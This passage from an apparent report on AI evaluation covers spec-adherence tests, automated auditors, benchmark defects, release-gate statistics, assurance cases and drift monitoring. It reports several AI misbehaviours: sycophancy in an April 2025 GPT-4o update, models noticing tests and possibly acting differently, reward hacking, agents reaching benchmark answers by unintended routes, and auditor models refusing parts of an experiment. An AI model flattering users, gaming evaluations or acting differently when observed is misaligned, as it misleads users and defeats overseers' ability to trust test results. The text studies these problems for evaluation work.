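The highest-scoring model is also the grader. This doesn't prove favouritism, since its successor scores nearly as high, but repeating the test with another company's grader would help to show whether the grading is biased. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight clauses by importance or by how often they matter in real use. The conversations are also simple and contain no deliberate attempts to trick the model. There are fewer than three conversations per clause on average, which is too few to show how reliably a model follows any particular rule.

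Outsiders had done similar work earlier. *SpecEval* (2025) used one model to write test prompts for each statement in a specification, a second to answer them and a third to judge the answers. Anthropic's models did best, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84% on Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec. Rhodes and Singer describe their work as, to their knowledge, the first to measure leading models against their own developers' specifications, but SpecEval preceded it by about a year.

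Rhodes and Singer wrote four tests for each rule, ranging from a plain request to one that pressures the model to break it. GPT-4o broke the Model Spec's hard constraints, the rules worded as strict obligations, in 58 of 160 tests (36%). On the hard constraints in Claude's Constitution, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed none of 88 tests and a Claude Sonnet model failed 3 of 87. These results don't compare the companies fairly because the documents differ in difficulty, and the same two Claude models failed about 19% of the hard-constraint tests for the Model Spec. Newer OpenAI models do better than GPT-4o. On a subset of the tests, GPT-5.5 failed 32% and GPT-4o failed 41%.

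The method of counting failures greatly affects the results. Rhodes and Singer also report that GPT-4o "fails" 71% of the hard constraints, counting a constraint as failed if the model fails any one of its four tests. The choice of grader also affects the violation rate. When three models each graded a smaller set of GPT-4o's answers, the rates were 22.5%, 35% and 42.5%. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed, so such tests are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model breaks the rules.

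Two other features of the study affect the absolute rates. The program that extracted the rules sometimes dropped their qualifications, so a model could fail for using an exception that the document allows. The study also left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content. Models usually obey those rules, so leaving them out lowers the measured compliance rate.

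Anthropic measures adherence to its constitution on a scale instead of with a pass rate. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, a summary of the method, a model creates situations in 40 areas where the constitution calls for something more specific than generally good behaviour. Each transcript gets scores from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model scores particularly high on adherence to the constitution. An average on this scale can show improvement between models, but it doesn't give the share of conversations in which a model breaks a rule.

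In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan doubts that a difference between 95% and 98% adherence necessarily means much. A low score may reflect a behaviour that is hard to train rather than a lack of effort, and two developers may test the same behaviour in ways that can't be compared. Publishing scores could also tempt developers to write vaguer specifications or leave out difficult rules. Chan still wants developers to publish results for every behaviour in a specification, or explain why they haven't tested it. This would at least expose gaps between claims and tests like the one Moshood and colleagues found.

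### AI agents as auditors

An automated auditor, a model instructed to investigate another model, can follow up on a suspicious answer, unlike a fixed list of prompts. For example, it might send the benefits model an application that only hints at hunger. If the reason in the response mentions an eviction instead, the auditor might write ten more applications to test when this happens.

*Automated Behavioral Audit* summarises how Anthropic tests its models' behaviour. For each model, the company runs 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 human-written scenarios. An investigating model plays the user, makes up tool results, and can rewind a conversation to try another approach. A separate model then scores the behaviour on about 30 dimensions. Anthropic has also released two open-source programs for such work. Petri explores many kinds of behaviour from short written instructions, and Bloom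 generates scenarios from a description of one behaviour to measure how often it occurs.

Audit results depend partly on the auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) presents evidence that an auditor's findings can change with the context it receives before it starts. Some auditors refused to do parts of the experiment, which left some comparisons incomplete.

Three models judged the transcripts in that study. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (read like kappa), was 0.63 for complying with harmful requests, 0.69 for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) and 0.75 for sycophancy. Krippendorff's rule of thumb requires at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. Two of the judges ranked the transcripts very similarly, with correlations of about 0.9, but their correlations with the third were between 0.60 and 0.73. In a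 majority vote, two judges that miss the same problems could regularly outvote the third.

Automatic detectors raise false alarms and miss real cases. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* reports that one flag on agents' behaviour was correct 75% to 87% of the times it was raised and caught 50% to 71% of the real cases. If 80% of the flags are correct and the detector finds 60% of the cases, 100 flags contain 80 of about 133 real cases, so the number of flags understates the problem. In the LEST study, by contrast, most flags were wrong. An office can't apply either study's correction to its own detector, so it has to measure both rates itself.

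### Why a good score may mislead

Some test cases are wrong. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used five models to look for defects in benchmark tasks. One task required the agent to use all genes that met a certain condition, but the program that produced the official answer first removed two samples that weren't mentioned in the instructions, so an agent that followed the instructions could be marked wrong. Human experts had missed the discrepancy, but all five models noticed it. In another task, an expert added an unnecessary rule about number format, since the grader already accepted both formats. Using both people and models to review test cases seems sensible because they overlook different things.

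Defects can affect a large part of a well-known benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems, graded by running tests on the model's code. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model's score therefore doesn't show how many points the model may have lost on correct solutions or gained by remembering answers.

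Answers can also leak during the test. BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure information on the web. In a revised system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported 11 more cases in which a group of agents had reached answers in unintended ways. After it blocked the leaks and reran those problems, eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic could make this correction only because it could examine how the agents had reached their answers.

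The scoring rule can change an evaluation's result even when the tasks are sound. In a June 2026 post, METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, gave three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on the scoring rule. METR did not consider the figures robust. A developer comparing such a result with a requirement should choose the scoring rule before seeing the scores.

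A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Its internal activity also appears largely to distinguish evaluations from real use. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behaviour. This is somewhat reassuring, but a small average effect could hide a large change on one requirement.

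A model's awareness of being tested is difficult to measure. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, but results from Petri suggested the opposite. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic seems confident the Petri result is wrong. Counting such remarks also misses cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

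The benefits office would do better to test the model on past applications, with the same forms, instructions and spelling mistakes as in daily work, than to add more artificial ones. If the model gave accurate reasons for 99% of the applications that looked like tests and 90% of the real ones, a larger set of artificial applications would only give the office a more precise estimate of the 99%.

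## Deciding whether a model may be released

The benefits office now has test results for its flagging model and must decide whether they are good enough to release it. Each result is an estimate from a limited number of cases. A model that catches 95% of the urgent applications in a test set might catch only 93% of those that arrive next year, even if nothing about the applicants changes. The office therefore needs a release gate that sets in advance how good the results must be and how many cases they must be based on.

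### How many cases a sound gate needs

A gate can accept a model that doesn't meet the specification or reject one that does. Alenezi calls a gate statistically sound at level $\delta$ if it limits the first mistake:

$$\Pr[V(c) = \text{accept} \mid c \notin \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{S})] \le \delta$$

Here $V$ is the decision procedure, and $c \notin \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{S})$ means the configuration $c$ is outside the acceptance region, so it misses at least one threshold. The chance that an unfit model passes must be at most $\delta$, whichever one the developers submit.

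Suppose the office sets $\delta$ at 5% and wants a measured recall of 0.97 to establish a true recall of at least 0.95. The number of urgent cases it needs depends on the method. The last column assumes that one application in ten is urgent.

| Method | Urgent cases | Applications to label |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's bound | 3,745 | About 37,500 |
| Normal approximation | About 320 | About 3,200 |
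| No misses allowed | 59 | About 590 |

Hoeffding's bound gives $n = \ln(1/\delta) / 2\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the margin of 0.02. The bound holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the most variable ones. A yes-or-no result varies most when the true rate is 50%, and its variance at 95% is about a fifth as large. Using the bound therefore makes the test much stricter than the office asked for. A model with a true recall of exactly 0.95 would score 0.97 or higher on 3,745 cases less than once in ten million attempts.

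The normal approximation gives a sample size of $n = z^2 p(1-p)/\epsilon^2$, with $p = 0.95$ and $z = 1.645$ for a 5% risk. It doesn't guarantee that the gate is sound, but the office can check this with an exact binomial calculation. With 320 cases, requiring a measured recall of 0.97 allows nine misses. A model with a true recall of 0.95 makes nine or fewer about 4% of the time, which is below the 5% limit, so the gate is sound in this case.

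The smallest test has 59 cases and requires the model to catch all of them, instead of reaching a recall of 0.97. A model with a true recall of 0.95 passes with probability $0.95^{59}$, which is just under 5%. This test saves a lot of labelling but rejects many good models. A model with a true recall of 0.97 passes 17% of the time, and one with 0.99 passes only 55% of the time. On the 320-case test, the first passes about half the time and the second almost always.

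Soundness at 5% means that an unfit model has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, but more than 5% of the accepted models may still be unfit. Suppose developers submit 100 versions over the years, 90 with a true recall just below 0.95 and 10 with 0.97, and the office tests each on 320 fresh cases. It would accept about 4% of the 90 and half of the 10, so about four of the nine accepted models would be unfit.

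The office also requires at least 90% recall in each language. Testing this with no misses allowed takes 29 urgent cases per language. A model with a true recall of 95% in all four languages would pass all four tests only about once in 400 tries, so the office needs more cases per language and some allowance for misses. It doesn't need a smaller $\delta$ for each test, because an unfit model falls short of at least one criterion and could be released only if it passed the test for that criterion. Checking the 20% limit on flags takes much less work, since nobody has to label an application to see whether the model flags it.

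Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, describe a program that calculates the required test set and then tests each new version automatically. They found that even experienced engineers at large technology companies could have no idea how to build a test set for a given reliability. Users of the program must also decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If the measured recall is 0.96 with a margin of 0.02, for example, the true value could be above or below 0.95. Users can have the program reject such models, which limits false acceptances, or accept them, which limits false rejections. For checks on minimum quality, most of the users they observed needed the program to accept them. Alenezi's definition requires rejection, which also suits the office because applicants are harmed by a wrongly accepted model.

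### Reusing a test set

These figures assume that the office tests one version on cases nobody has used before. If developers submitted 32 slightly unfit versions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 81%.

Renggli and colleagues correct for this by dividing the permitted risk among the $H$ versions. Their program measures accuracy, but recall is simply accuracy on urgent cases, so the same formula applies:

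$$n = \frac{\ln H + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

For 32 versions, with the office's margin and risk, this gives 8,077 urgent cases. That number is valid only if no version depends on earlier results, which the office could ensure by sending the results to someone outside the development team.

If developers learn after each attempt whether it passed, they can adjust the next version to suit the test set. After 32 attempts there are $2^{32}$ possible sequences of passes and failures, about four billion, and each could lead to a different model. To cover them all, Renggli and colleagues replace $H$ with $2^H$. The requirement rises only about fourfold, to 31,471 cases, because the formula takes the logarithm of this number. Their own examples use a much stricter $\delta$ of 0.0001, at which 32 versions need 6,279 cases for a margin of five percentage points and 156,955 for a margin of one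 point.

The larger figure still assumes that developers see only "pass" or "fail". If the office tells them the exact recall, or lets them read the missed applications for error analysis, they learn more about the test set and the guarantee no longer holds. Error analysis therefore needs cases from outside the test set.

Renggli and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the office replaces the test set as soon as a version passes. Until then every answer has been "fail", so only one history is possible at each step and 8,077 cases are enough. Developers can then use the old set for their own work. This suits a team that makes many attempts for each release, but a team whose versions usually pass would often need new cases.

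Much of the labelling requirement comes from Hoeffding's bound. The Chernoff bound, which uses the actual rates of 0.95 and 0.97, also gives a guarantee and reduces the two requirements to about 1,300 and 5,200 labels. Renggli and colleagues reduce the number further when comparing a new model with an old one, by labelling only the cases on which the two disagree. If they disagree on at most 10% of cases, 2,188 labels per version can be enough for a margin of one point at the stricter $\delta$ that Renggli and colleagues use.

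They tried their methods on eight successive models from a competition to classify emotions in text. Hoeffding's bound would have required 44,268 test cases, but the 5,509 available were enough for two of their three test conditions, and the third needed only a slightly wider margin. They selected the seventh model under all three conditions, although its developer would have preferred the eighth. If the benefits office labelled only the cases where its old and new models disagree, it could show that the new one is no worse, but not that either model catches 95% of urgent cases, since both might miss the same families with no food.

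### Writing release rules as code

An office with several criteria and a growing pile of records can easily forget a check. With policy-as-code, an organisation writes its rules as a program that runs whenever someone tries to release a model. Nirujan and colleagues describe one design, the O-C-K-E model by Nweke and Yeng, which links an obligation to a technical control, then to an executable check and the evidence it produces. The office's rules might look like this:

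| Obligation | Control | Executable check | Stored evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is accurate enough for its purpose | Test every version before release | At most nine misses in 320 urgent cases, on an unused test set | The result, with hashes of the model and test set |
| The training data has a known origin | Train only on registered archives | The data's hash is in the register | The register entry |
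| A person approves the intended use | A named manager reviews each version | A signed approval contains this model's hash | The signed approval |

The program also has to handle missing evidence. Suppose the rule is "block the release if recall is below 0.95" and nobody has run the test. In Rego, a common language for such rules, a comparison with a missing value has no result, so the rule doesn't block the release. A safer rule blocks every release unless a recall figure exists and is at least 0.95. Nirujan and colleagues report that Butt and colleagues use this fail-closed approach from data preparation to operation and keep signed evidence from each stage.

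A program can find all the required files and still miss that they don't belong together. *Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (2026) argues that policy engines such as Open Policy Agent, which runs rules written in the Rego language, check the state of a system but not the links between pieces of evidence. The hashes in the table guard against one such mismatch, an approval that belongs to an earlier model. A shared format helps others inspect the evidence. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) adapts OSCAL, a US format for security controls, to the EU AI Act. OSCAL has separate data models for the controls, the planned tests, the test results and any fixes still to be made.

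Requirements can also increase with risk. Nirujan and colleagues describe a scheme by Eraganeni in which higher-risk models need stricter checks, such as fairness tests, explanations and human approval, while lower-risk models need lighter ones. GovernAI, another system in their review, checks compliance with policies when a team registers, validates and deploys a model, and can quarantine the model or revoke its approval after a violation. The benefits office might require only automated tests for a faster version of the same model, but a full review before anyone uses the flags to decide who receives money.

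Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, try to make the choices behind such rules visible. They turn parts of the EU AI Act into 43 automatic checks. The Act requires "appropriate levels" of robustness without giving a number, so they calculate a threshold:

$$\tau = \max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}} - d)$$

The baseline is the performance the provider claims in its documentation, $d$ is the largest loss it will tolerate, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or standard. If the office used the same formula for recall, with a claim of 97%, a tolerance of one point and a floor of 95%, the threshold would be 96%. The program records all three inputs so that an assessor can challenge them. One weakness is that a provider can lower its threshold as far as the floor by claiming lower performance.

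Paul and Nandy compared their checks with manual audits of an advisory chatbot and a marketing generator. The checks reproduced all eight findings for the chatbot and all four for the generator. Checking the chatbot took 18 hours instead of 72, and 14 of the 18 were human review. The results are encouraging, but they cover only two systems, and Paul and Nandy don't say whether they wrote the checks before seeing the auditors' findings. They also report that attacks on the chatbot succeeded 23% and 8% of the time, but don't give the threshold that these results failed to meet.

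One of their findings shows how much can depend on the wording of a rule. Staff reviewed 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, which the program flagged as far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. "Detect" could mean finding at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, which takes 59 answers, only nine more than staff reviewed. It could also mean estimating the error rate to within five points, which takes about 385. Somebody has to choose between these meanings before the check can run.

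Other judgements can't be coded, such as whether the definition of "urgent" leaves someone out, whether missing 5% of urgent cases is acceptable, or whether an unusual situation justifies an exception. Paul and Nandy leave the legal classification of a system's risk to people, and they warn that a passing result covers only the encoded criteria. The program can check that a responsible person has recorded these judgements. The assurance case, the structured argument that the evidence is sufficient, has to show that they are convincing.

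Nirujan and colleagues cite work by Bena and colleagues in which language models used as graders changed their judgements when the prompts and examples were reordered. A release gate that relies on such a grader could therefore produce the opposite decision for the same model. The office should keep the order and the grader's version constant, and repeat any grading that comes out close to a threshold.

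### Releasing in stages

A model that passes the gate has been tested only on collected cases. In shadow running, the office sends live applications to the new model and records its flags, but staff don't see them, so no one's application is affected. This can reveal mismatched inputs, slow responses or too many flags. In ten working days, the office would receive about 3,000 applications, including about 300 urgent ones, which is nearly enough for the 320-case test if caseworkers label every application, including those the model didn't flag.

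Shadow running can't show whether staff will trust the flags or open the list every day, so the office needs a limited release, perhaps to one in ten applications chosen at random. This limits the harm from a bad model but also means the office learns more slowly. With 30 applications a day, about three would be urgent. A model with 95% recall would miss an urgent application about every seven days, and a model with 85% recall would miss one about every two days. A few days wouldn't be enough to distinguish them reliably, so the office should decide beforehand how long the release will last and which results would end it.

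If the results are bad, the office returns to the previous version. It must restore the whole earlier configuration, because combining old weights with new code or a new data format may create a system that nobody has tested. For a first model, which has no earlier version, Alenezi recommends a fallback such as a simpler model or fixed rules. The office could use a keyword list or read applications in order of arrival. After switching, it would also have to recheck the applications that the faulty model had already processed to find the people it missed.

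### OpenAI's release of a sycophantic model

OpenAI had several of these safeguards when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail why the company released the update anyway.

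OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model generally looked good, including those of behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which compare a small number of users' responses to a new version with responses to the old one. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. It decided that the positive response from users outweighed the testers' doubts.

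A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and the A/B tests also relied partly on those ratings. If people tend to reward agreement, that preference could make the model more sycophantic and also improve its test results. With more users, OpenAI could have measured more precisely how much people liked the model, but not whether it had become sycophantic.

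The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear to OpenAI that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The response was fairly quick, but a great many people were still exposed in those few days, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

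OpenAI's Model Spec already had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out in a quote published by Fortune (2025). However, the release decision did not depend on a check against that section. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests, and that behavioural problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, could block a release even on the basis of testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first and to describe known limitations when announcing an update.

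It makes sense to give testers' doubts more weight, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they object to most releases, their objections are little help in identifying the bad ones. A pipeline can't measure whether a model feels off, but it can block a release until each tester has recorded a verdict and someone has answered the objections. OpenAI also admits that it expected the update to be fairly subtle. Applying lighter checks to small changes is therefore risky, because developers may not know how large a change is until they have tested it.

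Wrongly releasing a model is also easier to discover than wrongly withholding one. Users exposed the mistake with GPT-4o within days, but if OpenAI had held back a harmless update, no public use would have revealed the error. More testing before release would help prevent both mistakes, although rare faults take many tests to find. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000, testers need about 3,000 representative conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

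## Assurance cases: arguing from test results to fitness for purpose

Suppose the benefits office's model passes every test at the release gate. It misses eight of 320 urgent applications, catches enough of them in each language and flags 18% of all applications. These results are a good reason to trust the model only if three things they don't show are also true: the 320 applications resemble those that will arrive next year, the caseworkers labelled them correctly, and staff will read flagged applications in time.

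An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when it concerns safety. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a common definition that also requires the argument to be compelling, comprehensible and valid.

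### The parts of the argument

An assurance case starts with a claim, a statement that can be true or false. The context is what the claim is about, such as the version of the model and its users. A strategy is how the author divides a claim into smaller ones, and evidence supports the smallest claims. An assumption is something the author accepts without argument.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) draws these parts as a tree. The main claim is a rectangle at the top, strategies are parallelograms, and the evidence appears in circles at the bottom. Context and assumptions sit at the side, and a small diamond marks a claim that still needs support. In words, the office's tree might look like this:

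- Main claim: staff see at least 95% of urgent applications within one working day.
- Context: online applications in four languages, read by intake staff, with the version of the model that passed the gate.
- Assumption: no more than about 21% of applications are urgent, since above that no model can meet both the 95% and the 20% requirement.
- Strategy: follow an urgent application from the applicant's need to the caseworker's desk.
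  - Claim 1: the definition of "urgent" covers the needs that can't wait. Evidence: a review by charities and caseworkers.
  - Claim 2: the model meets its requirements for catching and flagging applications. Evidence: the test results.
  - Claim 3: staff read every flagged application within one working day. Evidence: none yet.

The tests support only claim 2. Claim 3 has no support until the office has records from a limited release showing when staff opened each flagged application.

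This gap is easy to see in the tree only because the strategy included the staff. If the strategy had divided the main claim into one claim per language, every branch would have ended in a test result and the argument would have looked complete. A reviewer should therefore check the strategy before the evidence.

### How AMLAS builds a case

AMLAS is a method for building a safety case alongside a machine-learning component. In each of its six stages, the team fills in a template for part of the argument.

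| Stage | What the team starts with | What it produces, besides the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | The safety requirements that the component must meet |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and a check that they are valid |
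| 3. Data management | The model's requirements | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log of how the team made them; validation results |
| 4. Model learning | The model's requirements; development and internal test data | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and the verification data | Verification results and a log of the methods |
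| 6. Deployment | The model; the system's safety requirements and descriptions; realistic scenarios | Results from testing the whole system, and a log of expected errors |

Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that must identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead. In stage 2, "identify" becomes something a program can measure. For instance, the box the model draws around a pedestrian must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit.

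The model's developers never see the verification data from stage 3. The people who collect this data look for realistic ways to make the model fail, including combinations that ordinary data rarely contains, such as fog and ice together with an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road. In stage 5, every requirement must be checked at least once, by testing or mathematical proof. If the model fails, the team may have to go back to the data or even to the requirements.

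AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. It assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct and leaves the argument for them to a wider safety case, so it would mostly help the benefits office with claim 2. The template for stage 5 includes a claim that the test environment is sufficiently like the real one, but the guidance doesn't develop it.

### SMIRK, a complete published case

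In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS to the pedestrian-recognition component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. They published the code, the data and all 34 documents that AMLAS requires. As far as they knew, nobody outside the AMLAS team had applied the whole method before.

The operating conditions are deliberately simple. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight and with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed.

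When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a learned detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The monitor is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs images well when they resemble its training data, so SMIRK treats a large error as a sign that the image doesn't, and doesn't brake. SMIRK needs the monitor because braking for a harmless object can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

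Engineers who hadn't worked on the model tested it on 208,884 new images.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per 100 images, within 80 m | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector fails the first requirement without the monitor. Within 80 metres, the monitor cuts false detections from 330 to 23 but raises the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. (Some of the false detections were real pedestrians with badly fitting boxes.) The component has two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, which is more than the 1% allowed by the written requirement. Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets all its requirements, but their results use a limit of 3%.

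In their results, most of the additional misses caused by the monitor involve one simulated person, which the overall miss rate doesn't show. Of these 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, 2,546 involve a male construction worker and only 13 involve a woman in business clothes. If the three human figures in the test appear about equally often at that distance, the component misses the worker in roughly 9% of images, above the 7% limit that it meets overall. The monitor had learned from people in casual and business clothes, so it may have rejected his work clothes as unfamiliar. Borg and colleagues identify children as the most difficult group and show that the error limits still hold for them, but they don't do the same calculation for the worker.

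These misses could matter because SMIRK permanently ignores any object the monitor has rejected, so one mistake could keep the car from braking for a real person. In tests of the whole system, however, SMIRK braked immediately in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the worker, and never braked in the 13 scenarios with geometric shapes.

The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25. In one, a woman 20 metres away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second. SMIRK met its requirement to start braking when a collision was imminent, but the car had slowed by only 0.01 metres per second when it hit her. At their combined speed, they were about a second apart. A car that brakes hard for a second normally slows much more, so the simulated brakes or the timing need checking.

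The case does not cover night, bad weather, other traffic, deliberate attacks, or people sitting or lying on the road. The verification images show only three human figures and two kinds of shape, so even a large number of them gives little evidence about people who look different. Borg and colleagues also state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Still, outsiders can find weaknesses like the one with the construction worker only because the project published detailed results.

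### Tracing the claims about GPT-5

System cards for leading language models usually list claims and results without a complete argument connecting them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, *gpt 5*, reports, among other things, progress in reducing hallucinations and sycophancy and in following instructions. Moshood and colleagues describe a study in which Khuu and colleagues reconstructed the reasoning behind this card. They found 74 claims and traced them to 22 requirements, which they had to infer because the card doesn't state them as such. For each claim, they drew a diagram, simpler than one in GSN, showing the evidence and why it is supposed to support the claim.

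The support was very uneven. Of the 74 claims, 29 concerned the model's chemical and biological capabilities, while the requirements for fairness and for performance in several languages had one piece of evidence each. The evidence for fairness was a bias benchmark, and the card didn't define fairness. Eight requirements also relied largely on the same evidence, so a fault in one evaluation could weaken the support for several of them.

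Some unevenness is reasonable. OpenAI treated the more capable GPT-5 model as a high risk in biology and chemistry, so it had good reason to test more there, and one strong test can provide more evidence than ten weak ones. Another team might also infer a different list of requirements from the same card. The missing definition of fairness is a more serious problem, because without one nobody can tell how much the benchmark result proves. The benefits office avoids this problem by requiring 90% recall in every language. Khuu and colleagues examined only the written argument, whereas Moshood and colleagues tested claims from other system cards by prompting the models.

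A complete case like SMIRK's would be much harder to write for GPT-5. Borg and colleagues could describe SMIRK's operating conditions in a paragraph, but people use general-purpose language models for almost anything. A developer could more realistically argue for a narrower claim, such as that a model with certain safeguards won't give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. That argument wouldn't show whether the model suits a benefits office, which would need a separate case for its own use.

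### Objections to assurance cases

People who write an assurance case for their own system usually want to release it, so they may look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The AMLAS templates may encourage this, because each starts from the claim that the component, or part of its development, is good enough, which the team must then support.

One remedy is independent challenge. Hawkins and colleagues require verification to be sufficiently independent of development, which for critical systems may mean using a different team or organisation. This may not always be enough. SMIRK had separate testers, but they followed the planned tests, and the project still concluded that every requirement was met. Giving someone the task of finding reasons to reject the case would help. The benefits office could show its tree to a charity worker and ask which applicants the model is most likely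 to miss.

Another objection is that nobody can say how much confidence a finished case deserves. Suppose the office is 90% sure of each of its three claims. The main claim needs all of them, so if they are independent, the office should be about 73% sure that all three hold. Depending on how the possible errors overlap, the figure could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. The 90% figures are also partly guesswork, because the office can calculate the risk that an unfit model passes its test, but not the risk that its definition of "urgent" leaves someone out.

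For this reason, writing down the doubts is usually more useful than combining them into a single number. AMLAS asks authors to explain the assumptions, trade-offs and uncertainties in their argument. A manager who reads "we don't know whether staff open the list on Fridays" knows what to find out next, which she couldn't learn from a confidence of 73%. She still has to decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

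Assurance cases also go out of date, because each one covers a particular version of a system in a particular setting. Nirujan and colleagues argue that work done before deployment is not enough to establish trust in a machine-learning system, and that organisations should keep assessing it with evidence from daily operation. AMLAS requires developers to monitor the main assumptions during use and to prepare a response if one fails. In one example, a self-driving car that relies on daylight measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark.

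The office can do something similar by attaching a measurement and a response to each assumption in its tree. If caseworkers find that more than 21% of a random sample of applications are urgent, the office brings in the extra staff and applies the higher limit it planned for such weeks. A drift alarm could prompt a review of claim 2. But a new law could make more people's needs urgent without changing any of the measurements, so someone also has to reread the whole case whenever the law, the forms or the staff's routines change.

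## Monitoring a model after release

Once caseworkers rely on the flags, the office has to find out whether the model still meets the requirements it met at the release gate. Alenezi writes this goal as a condition that must hold at every time $t$:

$$c_t \in \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{S}_t)$$

The configuration in service, $c_t$, must stay within the acceptance region of the current specification, $\mathcal{S}_t$. Both can change over time because the office may retrain the model and a new law may change what counts as urgent.

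### Two kinds of change

Let $X$ be the content of an application and $Y$ its correct label. Their joint distribution has two factors:

$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

Data drift is a change in $P(X)$, the mix of applications. Concept drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the correct label for a given application. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* lists changed labelling standards among the causes of concept drift, so a memo that changes how caseworkers label applications can cause it even if applicants' circumstances stay the same. A program can measure data drift from the applications alone, but it needs correct labels to measure concept drift.

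A common measure for categories is the population stability index (PSI). If $e_i$ is the share of category $i$ in the reference data and $a_i$ its share now,

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Leaving aside the fourth language group, the three in which the model's recall was 0.97, 0.95 and 0.92 made up 70%, 20% and 10% of applications at release. A year later, they make up 50%, 25% and 25%. These changes add 0.067, 0.011 and 0.137 to the index, for a total of about 0.216. If each group has the same proportion of urgent cases, overall recall has fallen from 0.961 to 0.953, which is still above 95% despite the large change in the mix.

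*Monitoring data drift in deployed models*, from the documentation for Qlik's commercial product, treats an index of 0.25 or more as significant and recommends retraining above that level. But if the shares had moved to 90%, 7% and 3%, the index would have been 0.27 and recall would have risen to 0.967. The index measures how far the mix has moved, whether the model does better or worse on it.

In another case, the shares stay at 70%, 20% and 10% but the definition of "urgent" changes. Before a new law, 100 of every 1,000 applications were urgent and the model caught 96 of them. The law makes a cut-off power supply urgent, which adds 10 cases, two of which the model already flagged. It now catches 98 of 110, or 89%. The index is zero, and the model flags the same applications as before, so monitoring its outputs would not reveal the drop either.

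For numbers such as the length of an application, teams often use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic. It compares the share of values at or below each point $x$ in the two data sets and takes the largest difference:

$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)|$$

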